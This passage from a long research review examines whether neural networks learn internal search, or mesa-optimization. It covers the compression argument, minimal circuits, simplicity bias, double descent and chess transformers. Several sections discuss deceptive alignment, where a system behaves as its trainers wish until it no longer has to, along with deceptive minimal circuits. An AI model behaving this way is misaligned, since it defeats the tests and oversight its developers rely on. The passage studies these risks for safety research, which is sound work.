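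Demski used a weather example to show how gradually a good model of the weather can become a learner, with no obvious point where the change happens. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a network can learn that rule. If each rainy day makes the next more likely to be rainy, the network's forecasts of rain will improve as a wet spell continues, which already looks a little like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the network has to adapt to so many that a general way of learning may be easier to acquire than a separate response to each.

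GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, raised the same problem. It got better at a task when the prompt contained examples, even though its parameters stayed fixed. But the examples might only have helped it recognize the task. A few sums in the prompt, for instance, could indicate that the task was arithmetic without teaching GPT-3 any arithmetic.

Demski first called the DeepMind result significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common, but later revised this to a small amount of evidence. The discussion nevertheless led Demski to expect frequent inner alignment problems, because networks would probably continue along this spectrum as they grew. Shah agreed about the spectrum and was unsure how else anyone could have thought about it.

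So nobody had shown a mesa-optimizer by the paper's definition. In a later post, Demski uses the separate term *mesa-learning* for a system that learns to learn when its developers only wanted it to learn, and notes that this may or may not involve search. The experiment wasn't an example of Mesa≠Base either, because as far as anyone could tell, the network was trying to get payouts, which its training rewarded.

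### When a goal predicts something

A broad notion of goals can easily become uninformative. For any behavior, you can invent a goal that it achieves perfectly by giving a score of 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. Shah had made this point himself in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. You can describe the robot as a perfect maximizer of twitching, but you learn nothing about it by doing so.

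Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem by itself. If you knew what a system would do in every possible situation, you could work out a goal that fits all its behavior, but you wouldn't need one, because you would already know whether the system was safe. If you have seen only its behavior in training, many goals fit equally well. The agent in the red-door mazes, for example, might have been seeking doors or red things.

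A goal is informative because it is much shorter to state than the behavior it predicts. If we test the red-door agent in ten new mazes, each with four objects, one of them red, it takes two bits per maze to record which object the agent reaches first, or 20 bits in total. If "go to the red object" is one of 64 simple goals under consideration, naming it takes six bits. When the agent heads for the red object every time, those six bits replace the 20. An invented goal such as "reach the door in the first maze, the key in the second" and so on takes all 20 bits to state and doesn't predict what the agent will do in an eleventh maze.

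A goal also predicts what happens when you put something in the way. If you block one route, a system that is after the red object should find another. Dennett liked to discuss a digger wasp that leaves a paralyzed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimeters during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. Her behavior looks like provisioning a nest until someone interferes, and then it looks like a fixed routine. (Some wasps do give up the extra checks after a few rounds, so the insect is less mechanical than the story.)

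Langosco and colleagues' coin-game agent failed a test of this kind when it went through the wall at the end of the level. "Reach the end" had predicted its behavior well until then, but "move right" also predicts what it did at the wall, and moving right is barely a goal. The shape-seeking agents that Brown and Young tested support the looser notion better, because one set of preference scores predicted most of their choices.

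Demski raised a harder problem in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The argument is that a system needs an explicitly represented goal to tie its strategies together if it is to be systematically misaligned. If a network without a stored objective picks up one bad habit in training, there is little reason to expect the next to push in the same direction, so its mistakes should be scattered and may partly cancel out. Demski didn't think this was enough to stop worrying about controllers in general, but thought that an explicit goal, with or without search, might be the more useful definition. If the argument is right, Shah's middle level contains few dangerous systems that don't also store their goals. The lander is a partial counterexample. Its rules all refer to the same red patch, so they fail in the same direction without a stored goal, though only because the task is so simple.

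The looser notion is weakest on the case that most worried Hubinger and colleagues: a system that behaves as its trainers wish until it no longer has to. Until then, every test suggests that the system has the intended goal, and the intentional stance gives you no reason to doubt it. To doubt it, you would need to know something about how the system works or what training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues had defined optimizers by their internals partly to address what training tends to produce. A commenter on Demski's 2021 post read it as arguing that, at the limit of competence, goal-directed systems will have a simple internal model built around a goal rather than a mess of heuristics. The commenter didn't think this had to be search.

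## Whether search is the shortest description of a good policy

The idea that highly competent systems will be simple inside has a counterpart in the 2019 paper, in an argument that Hubinger and colleagues called the compression of complex policies. It runs in steps:

1. In a complex task, it takes a great many bits to list the right response to every situation.
2. It takes far fewer bits to write down a search procedure that works out those responses.
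3. Training prefers policies with short descriptions.
4. Training is therefore drawn to search.

A policy's *description length* is the number of bits needed to write it down, for example as a computer program. People in these debates often talk about "simplicity" without explaining what they mean, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has complained, but Hubinger uses it to mean the length of the code. On this account, a mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it follows, because the network only has to store a way of finding that policy. Step 3 is a claim about gradient descent, and it could be false even if search is the most compact way to write down good behavior.

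### One long maze

The paper's example is a program that receives a maze and has to output a path from start to finish. The paper gives no numbers for it, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the path passes 2,000 junctions, each with a choice of left or right. Storing the route takes one bit per junction, or 2,000 bits, while a program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take 800. A training process that looked for the shortest program would therefore pick the one that can solve any maze, even if it had only ever used this one. The argument from varied tasks can't explain that result when there is only one maze.

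With 100 junctions, the stored route takes only 100 bits and wins easily. The two programs are equally long at 800 junctions.

Even for the long maze, the route takes 2,000 bits only if the turns look like coin flips. If the correct turn is left 95% of the time, you can mostly record the exceptions. The route then takes about 573 bits, plus a short program to unpack it, and storing it may again take fewer bits than storing a search procedure. Heuristics exploit regularities like this one. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues noted that a classifier trained on random noise probably gains nothing from compression.

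The example also compares search only with memorization, but a short policy that works across many mazes doesn't have to be a search. "Keep your right hand on the wall" solves any maze whose walls are all connected, and might take 150 bits to write down, far fewer than the explorer. It is a heuristic because it responds to the nearest wall and never compares routes. In a maze with detached walls it can go in circles forever, so the explorer's extra bits are useful there.

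### The bits that come with the maze

The maze program's input contains most of what the program needs. The maze specifies where the program can move and where each move leads, and the task makes the exit the goal. A network that controls a table-clearing robot gets only camera images, so training has to supply the knowledge of options, consequences and values that a search depends on.

Heuristics need some of this knowledge too. "Pick up wine glasses by the stem" is useless to a network that can't recognize a wine glass. Let $S$ be the length of the search procedure, $G$ the length of the objective, and $R$ the length of the list of responses that the heuristics store. Let $W_s$ be the knowledge of the world that the searcher needs, and $W_h$ the knowledge that the heuristics need. Search gives the shorter description if

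$$S + G + W_s < R + W_h \quad \text{or, equivalently,} \quad R > S + G + (W_s - W_h)$$

In the maze, both knowledge terms are close to zero, so even a fairly short list of turns is longer than the search. For the robot, suppose $S$ is still 800 bits and the objective takes 500. A planner has to predict what happens when a glass tips over, whereas a rule may only have to recognize the glass, so let $W_s$ be 50,000 bits and $W_h$ 40,000. Search is then shorter only if the list of responses takes more than 11,300 bits. Most of that threshold comes from the extra knowledge that a planner needs, which the maze example leaves out, and only 7% comes from the search procedure.

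Hubinger and colleagues had a partial answer. A mesa-optimizer that can work out the important features of its environment as it runs needs less information in advance, so it can be much simpler. That would reduce $W_s$, but it would also add the length of a learning procedure, and the network would perform worse until it had learned enough.

A network can also store a generator for its objectives instead of a list of them. In a related discussion in August 2022, a participant pointed out that a compact rule could produce a different objective in each situation, such as checkmate in chess and scoring goals in football. A network with such a rule might be compact and run a search without having a single objective that applies everywhere.

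### Saving bits by spending time

Short programs can take a very long time to run. Suppose the 2,000-junction maze lies on a grid of 500 × 500 squares. Again with invented lengths, three programs for it compare like this:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps to run |
|---|---|---|
| Output the stored route | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Explore, marking the squares already visited | 800 | Up to about 250,000 |
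| Try every sequence of turns | 500 | Up to about $2^{2000}$ |

The shortest program would never finish. The explorer needs 300 extra bits to keep track of where it has been, which makes an otherwise impossible computation easy.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavors them because it rewards work done in advance. This led them to what they called a speculative conjecture about circuits.

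### The smallest circuit

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, such as AND and OR. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

A program can contain one instruction and repeat it a thousand times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition, so a search that is short as a program can be enormous as a circuit. A circuit for our single maze could output the 2,000 turns with almost no gates. A circuit that explored the maze by updating every square at each of 2,000 steps would need hundreds of millions of gates.

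Paul Christiano had asked in *Open question*, in May 2018, whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. He suspected that it couldn't. If a circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well. The obvious proof would show how to build the smaller circuit from any daemon. But the useful part of the computation could be so scrambled with the rest that no efficient procedure could extract it.

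In September 2019, three months after the paper came out, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that small circuits might have to search. A circuit with only a few problems to solve can store the answers. The table of answers grows with each added problem, while a procedure that learns the answers stays about the same size, so with enough problems the learning procedure is smaller. A circuit that had to solve every possible maze on a 500 × 500 grid could not store a route for each. Hubinger added that even if the circuit is as small as possible, the policy it finds by learning might not be. In that case, any safety that comes from smallness would not carry over to that policy.

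Shah doubted that the smallest circuit would learn a good policy when it could contain the policy from the start. He argued that people use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write the direct program, which would be faster. He thought the pressure that removes scheming should remove search too. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function from a very large set, where it seems hard to do better than something like gradient descent. Shah agreed that a giant table would do worse in such a case, but he still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, with learning needed only when you don't know enough to write them down.

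Hubinger's post also contains a formal proof, but a commenter noticed that the proof never uses the premise that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them, you can combine the set into a single task whose smallest circuit also behaves deceptively. The proof therefore gives no evidence about whether small circuits search. Hubinger had assumed that they do, based on the argument about tables.

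### A fixed budget

Training a neural network doesn't reward small circuits or fast programs. Developers choose the network's size in advance, and each pass through it takes about the same amount of arithmetic, however well the network uses that arithmetic. Ivan Vendrov used this point to argue against the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022).

Vendrov argued that human programmers like short programs because a programmer's time usually costs far more than a computer's, and that with no limit on computation, the shortest program would usually be some kind of search. His extreme case was bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Gradient descent, by contrast, optimizes the settings of a computation whose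 shape is already fixed. As an example, Vendrov gave a computation with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

The stored route fits this budget easily, but the maze explorer would need more than the 50 steps allowed. It would have enough memory, since marking the 250,000 squares takes about 31 kilobytes, and the total of 5 billion operations is more than enough. But exploration spreads outward one square at a time, so it can't get past 2,000 junctions in 50 steps. A cleverer method could work out which squares connect, double the distance covered in each round, and finish in 18 rounds, but it would have to keep track of 62.5 billion pairs of squares, far too many for the memory.

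Even a search that fits in the network uses resources that could go to something else. Imagine a chess network choosing among 30 legal moves. It can use all its computation to propose one move, or it can evaluate each of the 30 resulting positions with a thirtieth as much. The second design is better only if 30 crude evaluations lead to a better move than one careful computation, however short the code for comparing them is. Vendrov wrote that "search isn't free" and concluded that gradient descent was much less likely to produce search than people commonly believed, though he admitted that nobody really knew what kind of program it produces in realistic settings. The 2022 commenter who doubted that a model could compare more than a tiny fraction of $10^{100}$ plans was also relying on the fact that a network's resources are limited.

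Vendrov allowed for exceptions. A network that faces a different random maze every time has few shortcuts to learn, so a preference for simplicity could favor search. He also limited the argument to selection, in the sense of *Selection vs Control*, so gradient descent could still produce a network that steers toward an internally stored target, as a thermostat does.

Vendrov thought humans, the usual example of a learned optimizer, were a poor guide to neural networks because evolution has to work through the genome. The human genome holds roughly 6 billion bits for the entire body, and an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, so evolution could not specify each one. Hubinger and colleagues had called this an information funnel and pointed out that deep learning lacks one, since gradient descent sets every parameter directly. If search is a compact way to build a brain, evolution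 was under strong pressure to find it, but gradient descent may not be.

A commenter replied that Vendrov was making too much of the funnel. The commenter said that search seemed central to what humans can do, and that anyone who disagreed should describe an algorithm that is nearly as capable and never searches. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. He admitted that he had only hinted at an alternative. He offered AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, as a system that very likely acts without evaluating many possibilities, but this was a guess, since nobody had examined the network's internals.

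Vendrov also questioned whether short programs are safer. In the "3n + 1" procedure, you halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. The rule is short, but its results are hard to predict. Starting from 26, you reach 1 in ten steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 steps and goes as high as 9,232. If short descriptions can produce behavior this hard to predict, a compact search with a readable objective might surprise its developers more than a large collection of heuristics would.

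### Planning without listing plans

Two days after Vendrov's post, John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objected that the skeptics wrongly pictured search as "babble and prune", in which a system generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. He agreed that training wouldn't favor such an inefficient method, but said that people don't plan that way either.

Wentworth's example is a trip to buy groceries. There are a dozen stores, so you don't need to worry about the location yet. Your calendar is nearly full, so you look for a free slot first. The frozen food has to go straight home, which points to a slot at the end of the day, and then you choose a store near wherever you will be. If a trip involves five decisions with 20 options each, there are 3.2 million possible trips. Someone who settles the decisions one at a time looks at no more than 100 options. (This works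 only as long as an early choice doesn't ruin the later ones, and so you start with the tightest constraint.)

Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan, so it can use any shortcuts that make planning tractable. Many of these shortcuts depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. For example, if your time is scarce, "find a free slot first" helps as much with a dentist's appointment as with groceries.

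That changes the bit count for the robot. The planner needs a fixed 10,800 bits for its search procedure and extra knowledge, plus 500 bits for each goal. If heuristics take 5,000 bits per goal, they are shorter than the planner for one goal (5,000 bits against 11,300) but longer for three (15,000 against 12,300). But heuristics can also be reused. If four fifths of each goal's list works for every goal, the planner is shorter only when there are at least 14 goals.

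A system trained on one task can still have many goals, because planning splits a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, you might first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The same procedure can find both routes if it accepts any destination. Wentworth argued that this favors a search whose target can be changed over one with a fixed target.

Vendrov replied that he now thought inner search was substantially more likely. He thought general methods for producing heuristics were a strong argument for it, despite the computation search takes. He accepted the argument about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer normally has its own parameters, so a procedure needed in ten layers must be stored ten times, and much of the saving disappears.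 He still rejected the compression argument for the networks of the time because he didn't think gradient descent selects for short descriptions.

His reservation about transformers applies to a single pass. When the language models of 2026 read back their written reasoning, each step goes through the same parameters again, so they can reuse one stored procedure thousands of times and aren't limited to 50 sequential steps. This makes search more practical than it was in the systems Vendrov described, at least when a model carries it out in its written reasoning.

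### Words and networks

Some of this dispute is about vocabulary, because Vendrov and Wentworth agreed fairly closely on what the person planning the trip is doing. Vendrov observed that human problem solvers may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, and called such reasoning "not very search-like". Under Wentworth's definition, the same reasoning is a prime example of search.

Wentworth's definition also classifies some cases awkwardly. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, calculates the answer without trying any candidates. Vendrov thought it very strange to call that a search, and Oliver Sourbut made a similar complaint about matrix inversion under Wentworth's post. Leon Lang doubted that anyone can avoid listing options entirely. A website that shows which stores are open has to go through a database to find them, and chess players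 sometimes consider one move after another. Wentworth answered that listing is fine once the problem has been reduced to a small one, and that most of the work is in reducing it. Three months later, *Searching for Search* (2022) still found it unclear what "search" covers, and noted how little anyone knew about which algorithms networks learn.

For safety research, the number of candidates matters less than whether a planner takes its goal as a separate input, as the ball-throwing machine does. Whether trained networks contain such a planner is an empirical question that choosing a definition can't settle.

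Researchers also can't work out from definitions how long the rival descriptions are. No general method can find the shortest program for a given behavior, but researchers could compare the smallest networks that reach the same skill with and without a built-in planner, and see how the gap in size changes as they add goals. To test Vendrov's point about computation, they could keep the total arithmetic the same and vary how many steps a network can take in sequence. If the limit on steps holds search back, deeper networks should search more. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested checking whether an agent can produce new heuristics for an unfamiliar task or only reuses those it already has. An agent that can produce new ones has something more general than a list of responses, but researchers would still have to look inside it to find out whether it stores its goal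 separately from the rest.

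## Whether gradient descent favors short descriptions

The compression argument for learned search works only if training prefers policies with short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues thought that almost every base optimizer would have a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to find solutions that are simple by some measure, and that a stronger bias would make mesa-optimizers more likely. Researchers have since found good evidence of such biases in neural networks, but the argument depends on program length, and most of this evidence is about other kinds of simplicity.

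### Three meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple in the sense that a short program computes it. The length of the shortest such program is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A function can also be simple in the sense that small changes to the input rarely change the output much, however long its program is. People also call a network simple when its parameters, or *weights*, are small, or when changing them slightly doesn't hurt its performance.

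In a comment on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), John Maxwell gave two examples of how being smooth differs from having a short description. The first is a random walk, which is smooth but takes a long time to describe. If a line moves up or down by 1 at random, 1,000 times, it never makes a large jump, but recording it takes 1,000 bits. The second is a tall square wave. A line that switches between 0 and 100 every ten steps isn't smooth, but one line of code can describe it.

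The size of the weights is another separate measure, because weights of different sizes can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply by a second weight. If both weights are 1, their squares add up to 2. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves every output the same but raises the sum of squares to 100.01.

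Maxwell knew of no argument that smooth functions should have short descriptions. The usual penalty on large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, and storing each weight with fewer digits shortens the description without making the network smoother. Even if gradient descent finds compressible functions and mesa-optimizers are compressible, it doesn't follow that gradient descent finds mesa-optimizers. Maxwell pointed out that cats and dogs are both mammals, but that doesn't make a cat likely to be a dog. Maxwell still expected short descriptions to matter in the long run, since a general AI system would probably have to remove redundancy from its thinking to stay competitive.

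### Where the bias could come from

Hubinger and colleagues listed three sources of simplicity bias. Developers can add this bias deliberately, by penalizing large weights or reusing the same weights in many places. An image network might slide a single 3 × 3 filter over 784 positions, which takes 9 weights, whereas a separate filter for each position would take 7,056. The network's design can also make simple functions more likely without any penalty. Finally, a small network can't store everything that would help, so training has to get as much performance as possible from the available space.

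Reusing weights comes closest to favoring short programs, since programs also save space by reusing code. Limited capacity also favors compression, but only while the network is short of space. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can hold 16 billion bits. If a long list of heuristics fits in that space, limited capacity doesn't push training to replace it with something shorter.

Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks the *information funnel* of evolution, which has to build a brain from a much smaller genome. The 2019 paper allowed for one exception, a system that learns to design networks. Such a system would need a single policy for producing designs that work on all its problems, which could restore the funnel.

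### When half an algorithm earns nothing

A preference for short programs only matters among programs that gradient descent can find. Gradient descent may not be able to reach search through small improvements, since half a search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Hubinger and colleagues thought a lot would depend on how well training can escape from dead ends.

A standard test problem called *sparse parity* shows how a short program can be hard to reach. A network receives 20 random input bits and must output whether a particular three of them contain an odd number of ones, without being told which three. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so once you have the rule, naming the right set takes only about ten more bits of description. But a network that has found two of the three input bits is still right only half the time, no better than guessing, because the third is as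 likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged.

The difficulty depends on the training data. If each bit is a one only 10% of the time, the third bit is usually zero, and a network that uses only the other two is right 90% of the time. Training can then improve on this partial solution. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing that gradient-trained networks can learn parities when the inputs are unevenly distributed, and that a variant of gradient descent can learn sparse parity from about as few examples as a known theoretical limit allows.

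Something similar might happen with search. Looking one step ahead doesn't help in a maze whose exit is 2,000 junctions away, but it does help in a tiny maze. Training on mazes of every size could therefore reward a partial search and then gradually extend it. Judging whether a network could learn to search thus requires knowing what it trains on.

### Drawing networks at random

One way to look for a bias in the design of networks is to choose the weights at random instead of training them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, and the network could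 express almost all of them.

The researchers drew up to ten billion sets of weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%. Extending that curve far beyond what ten billion draws can show directly gives an estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude between the most and least common functions.

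The common functions were all simple by a measure related to file compression, which looks for repeated patterns in the list of 128 outputs. Frequency also went with having a short logical formula and with outputs that changed less when the inputs changed. These measures agreed with one another in general, though with some differences. Valle Pérez and colleagues explained the pattern with a bound on the probability of a function $f$:

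$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network's design. The upper bound falls exponentially as functions get more complex, so a complex function must be rare, though a particular simple function can be rare too.

One way to understand the bias is to count how many bits of a network's parameters must be set correctly to produce a given function. If one function requires 100 bits and another requires 200, randomly drawn parameters will produce the first about $2^{100}$ times as often. This count is a kind of description length, but the description is in that network's parameters, which may have no compact way to express a loop. A search that is short in an ordinary programming language could therefore take far more bits in the network.

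To apply the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples more or less evenly from the weights that fit the training data. If so, training is more likely to find a function that takes up more of the space of possible weights. They argued that the bias would probably matter even if the assumption was only roughly true, because the differences in probability are so large.

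### The argument over double descent

In December 2019, Hubinger and Shah disagreed about what new experiments implied about simplicity. According to traditional statistics, a model's errors on new data first fall and then rise as the model gets larger, because a large model starts to fit chance patterns in its training examples. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that the errors of many neural networks then fall a second time. The errors peak at the *interpolation threshold*, where the network is only just able to fit all its training examples.

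In their main experiment, they trained image classifiers of different widths, up to the standard size, for 4,000 passes through data in which they had deliberately mislabeled 15% of the images. They also found double descent in simpler image networks and in transformers that translated text. It could also happen during a single training run, when a large network's errors on new images fell, rose, and fell again. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 examples gave worse translations than training on 4,000, because the larger set moved the threshold closer to the network's size.

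The effect was strongest with wrong labels. Some peaks appeared without them, but on one commonly used set of images the peak flattened into a plateau. Nakkiran and colleagues did not settle on a cause. Their intuition was that, at the threshold, effectively only one setting of the network fits the data, and forcing it to fit the wrong labels ruins everything else it has learned. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent finds a good one "for reasons we don't yet understand", according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*.

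Hubinger thought the reason was a bias toward simplicity. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* called the results strong evidence that modern machine learning depends on built-in preferences for simple and fast solutions, and argued that these preferences create strong incentives for mesa-optimization. In the follow-up, Hubinger concluded that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones. If two networks both fit the training data perfectly, they differ only in which of their available solutions gradient descent preferred. The larger network had more solutions available and generalizes better, so if gradient descent roughly prefers simplicity, the larger network must have ended up with the simpler solution.

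This was meant to rebut the idea that simplicity stops mattering as AI improves. In theory, enough data overwhelms any initial preference. But networks were growing along with their data, and Hubinger argued that all the improvement past the threshold comes from the preference for simplicity. Hubinger suspected that the "essential complexity" would fall if you could measure it, but didn't claim that the full list of weights gets shorter, since weights contain a lot of random noise.

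Shah reasoned in the opposite direction. He was confident that larger models are more complex, so he concluded that "something crazy is happening with double descent". He had dismissed an earlier paper on the effect. The experiments convinced him that it was real, but he doubted that it occurred in most realistic settings. The commenter samsamoa raised the related objection that developers normally stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, which makes the peak disappear. Hubinger agreed about the peak but still thought that bigger models have better biases.

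The timing also puzzled Shah. A penalty on large weights applies from the first step of training, so it should help at the threshold as well as beyond it. Extra weights might give a large network room to become simpler without fitting the data any worse, but that wouldn't explain why the same network gets worse and then better during one run. Hubinger suggested that training gives simplicity too little priority compared with fitting the data, so simplicity mostly matters once the network fits the data. Shah agreed that this would explain the pattern but thought the imbalance itself needed an explanation. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) later proposed that it arises because the patterns that generalize better are also slower to learn. The paper applies the same idea to *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones, and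 much later gets those right too.

Whatever the explanation, Shah expected powerful AI systems to have far too much data to fit perfectly, so they would never get past the threshold. The largest version of GPT-2 already couldn't fit all of its data. He didn't think the case for mesa-optimization should depend on double descent anyway, since humans are probably short of capacity in the same sense and he counted them as mesa-optimizers. (He was using his looser meaning of the word.)

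A more basic problem with Hubinger's inference is that the double descent experiments didn't measure the length of any program. Hubinger took better performance on new data as a sign of simplicity, on the grounds that Occam's razor is the right rule for choosing between explanations. But the results would look the same if gradient descent preferred smooth functions or small weights. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-Off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2020) accounted for double descent without mentioning simplicity. Networks of the same kind trained on different samples of data disagree more with one another as they get larger, up to a point, and then less. As size increases, total error can fall steadily or have a peak, depending on how large this disagreement is compared with the errors the networks share. Shah liked this explanation, though it leaves open why larger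 networks eventually agree more.

In an August 2022 discussion, one participant first recommended *Deep Double Descent* as evidence that gradient descent favors low complexity. After more thought, they decided that gradient descent probably doesn't favor short programs, and cited Maxwell's comment.

### Transformers and small weights

Recent work has found that transformers have a strong bias, mostly toward functions whose outputs rarely change when the input changes slightly. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews studies in which this bias was stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older, recurrent architecture. Full parity, which is whether the whole input contains an odd number of ones, is the opposite extreme because changing any single bit changes the answer, even though a very short program can compute it. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that functions like this are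 hard for transformers to learn because small changes to the weights that compute them ruin the result.

The bias toward simplicity can also prevent learning. *Sometimes less is more* describes experiments on sparse parity and similar functions in which transformers were so biased toward simplicity that researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from. Changing the function that each unit applies to its input can weaken the bias, and some specially designed units favor complexity instead.

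The review also covers more direct evidence from a 2023 study, in which transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fit their training data. RASP is a language based on the operations a transformer can perform. This result supports the compression argument better than smoothness does, but a search that repeats one step many times may be a long program in RASP. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists several studies that tested for a built-in simplicity bias, and one by Nikankin and colleagues that points to a lack of it. Its own method adds description length to the training objective.

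There is now a proof that connects small weights to short programs. Developers commonly use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered transformers that run the same layer over and over, with as much memory as they need and weights stored to a fixed precision $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the number of bits in the shortest program for a function $f$, and let $W(f)$ be the smallest total size of the weights in any such transformer that computes $f$. For long programs,

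$$W(f) \approx \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

To get the total for a network, you divide the size of each weight by $\delta$, raise each quotient to a fixed power and add them up. If every nonzero weight has size $\delta$, the smallest the precision allows, the total is the number of nonzero weights. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as programs get longer. As a rough illustration, a program of 1,000 bits corresponds to about 100 such weights, and a program of a million bits to about 50,000.

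The result applies to the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions doesn't favor short programs in the same way. And the network can loop any number of times, so the theorem doesn't penalize a short program that takes a very long time to run.

Musat compares the theorem with a 2025 result by Jacot about ResNets, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers without looping. In a ResNet, small weights correspond to a small circuit. Hubinger and colleagues had conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer, but they expected short programs to favor one. The same penalty on weights could therefore push a looped network toward learned search and an ordinary network away from it.

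### Would this reward search?

The best-supported bias of gradient descent is toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. This bias alone can't favor a search over a set of heuristics that always gives the same answers, because the two compute the same function. It can matter only where their answers would differ, and there it may count against search. Moving one wall in a maze can change the entire shortest route, so a good planner's outputs are often sensitive to small changes in its input.

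A bias toward small weights can favor one of two networks that behave identically. Whether it favors search depends on how the network reuses its weights. The case that it does is weakest for a single pass through a transformer and stronger for language models that reason in writing, which reuse their weights at every step. Musat notes that written reasoning lets transformers run any program, as looping does. But nobody has shown that ordinary training gets close enough to the smallest weights for the theorem to describe the networks it produces.

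These results also come mostly from image classification, translation and artificial functions. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions determine which situations it sees next. If it learns simple habits first, it may rarely reach situations where searching would earn more reward, so a bias that looks mild in a classifier could have a larger effect. The reinforcement learning framework by van der Weij and colleagues could help measure this effect.

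Researchers could test the disputed step because compilers such as Tracr can turn a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. They could build one transformer that solves a set of mazes by searching and another that solves the same mazes with heuristics. They would then combine the two in a larger network, with trainable weights on each one's contribution, and continue training with weight decay. If gradient descent favors the search, the contribution of the heuristics should shrink toward zero. Training a second network on the same mazes from random weights would test whether gradient descent can find a search on its own. If training keeps the built-in search but never produces one from random weights, the obstacle is reaching a search, not a preference for heuristics. Running both tests with and without looping would show whether search gains the advantage that Musat's theorem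 suggests when it is the shorter program.

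## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Researchers can also look for a search inside a trained network. Much of the detailed work has been on games, where participants in the 2019 debate had made predictions specific enough to check. Shah expected larger chess networks to keep improving without a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn one to play chess well. Both could be right, because a network that plays without an external search might still look ahead internally.

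### Chess without a tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play chess without tree search. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The transformers learned to predict these estimates, 15.3 billion in all. During a game, a short program uses the transformer to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest prediction.

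The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But the rating somewhat overstates the transformer's strength. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. In positions that were already won, it also tended to switch between winning strategies without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its five best moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.

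They also ran a tournament between programs, which included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design:

| Player | Tree search during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
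| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

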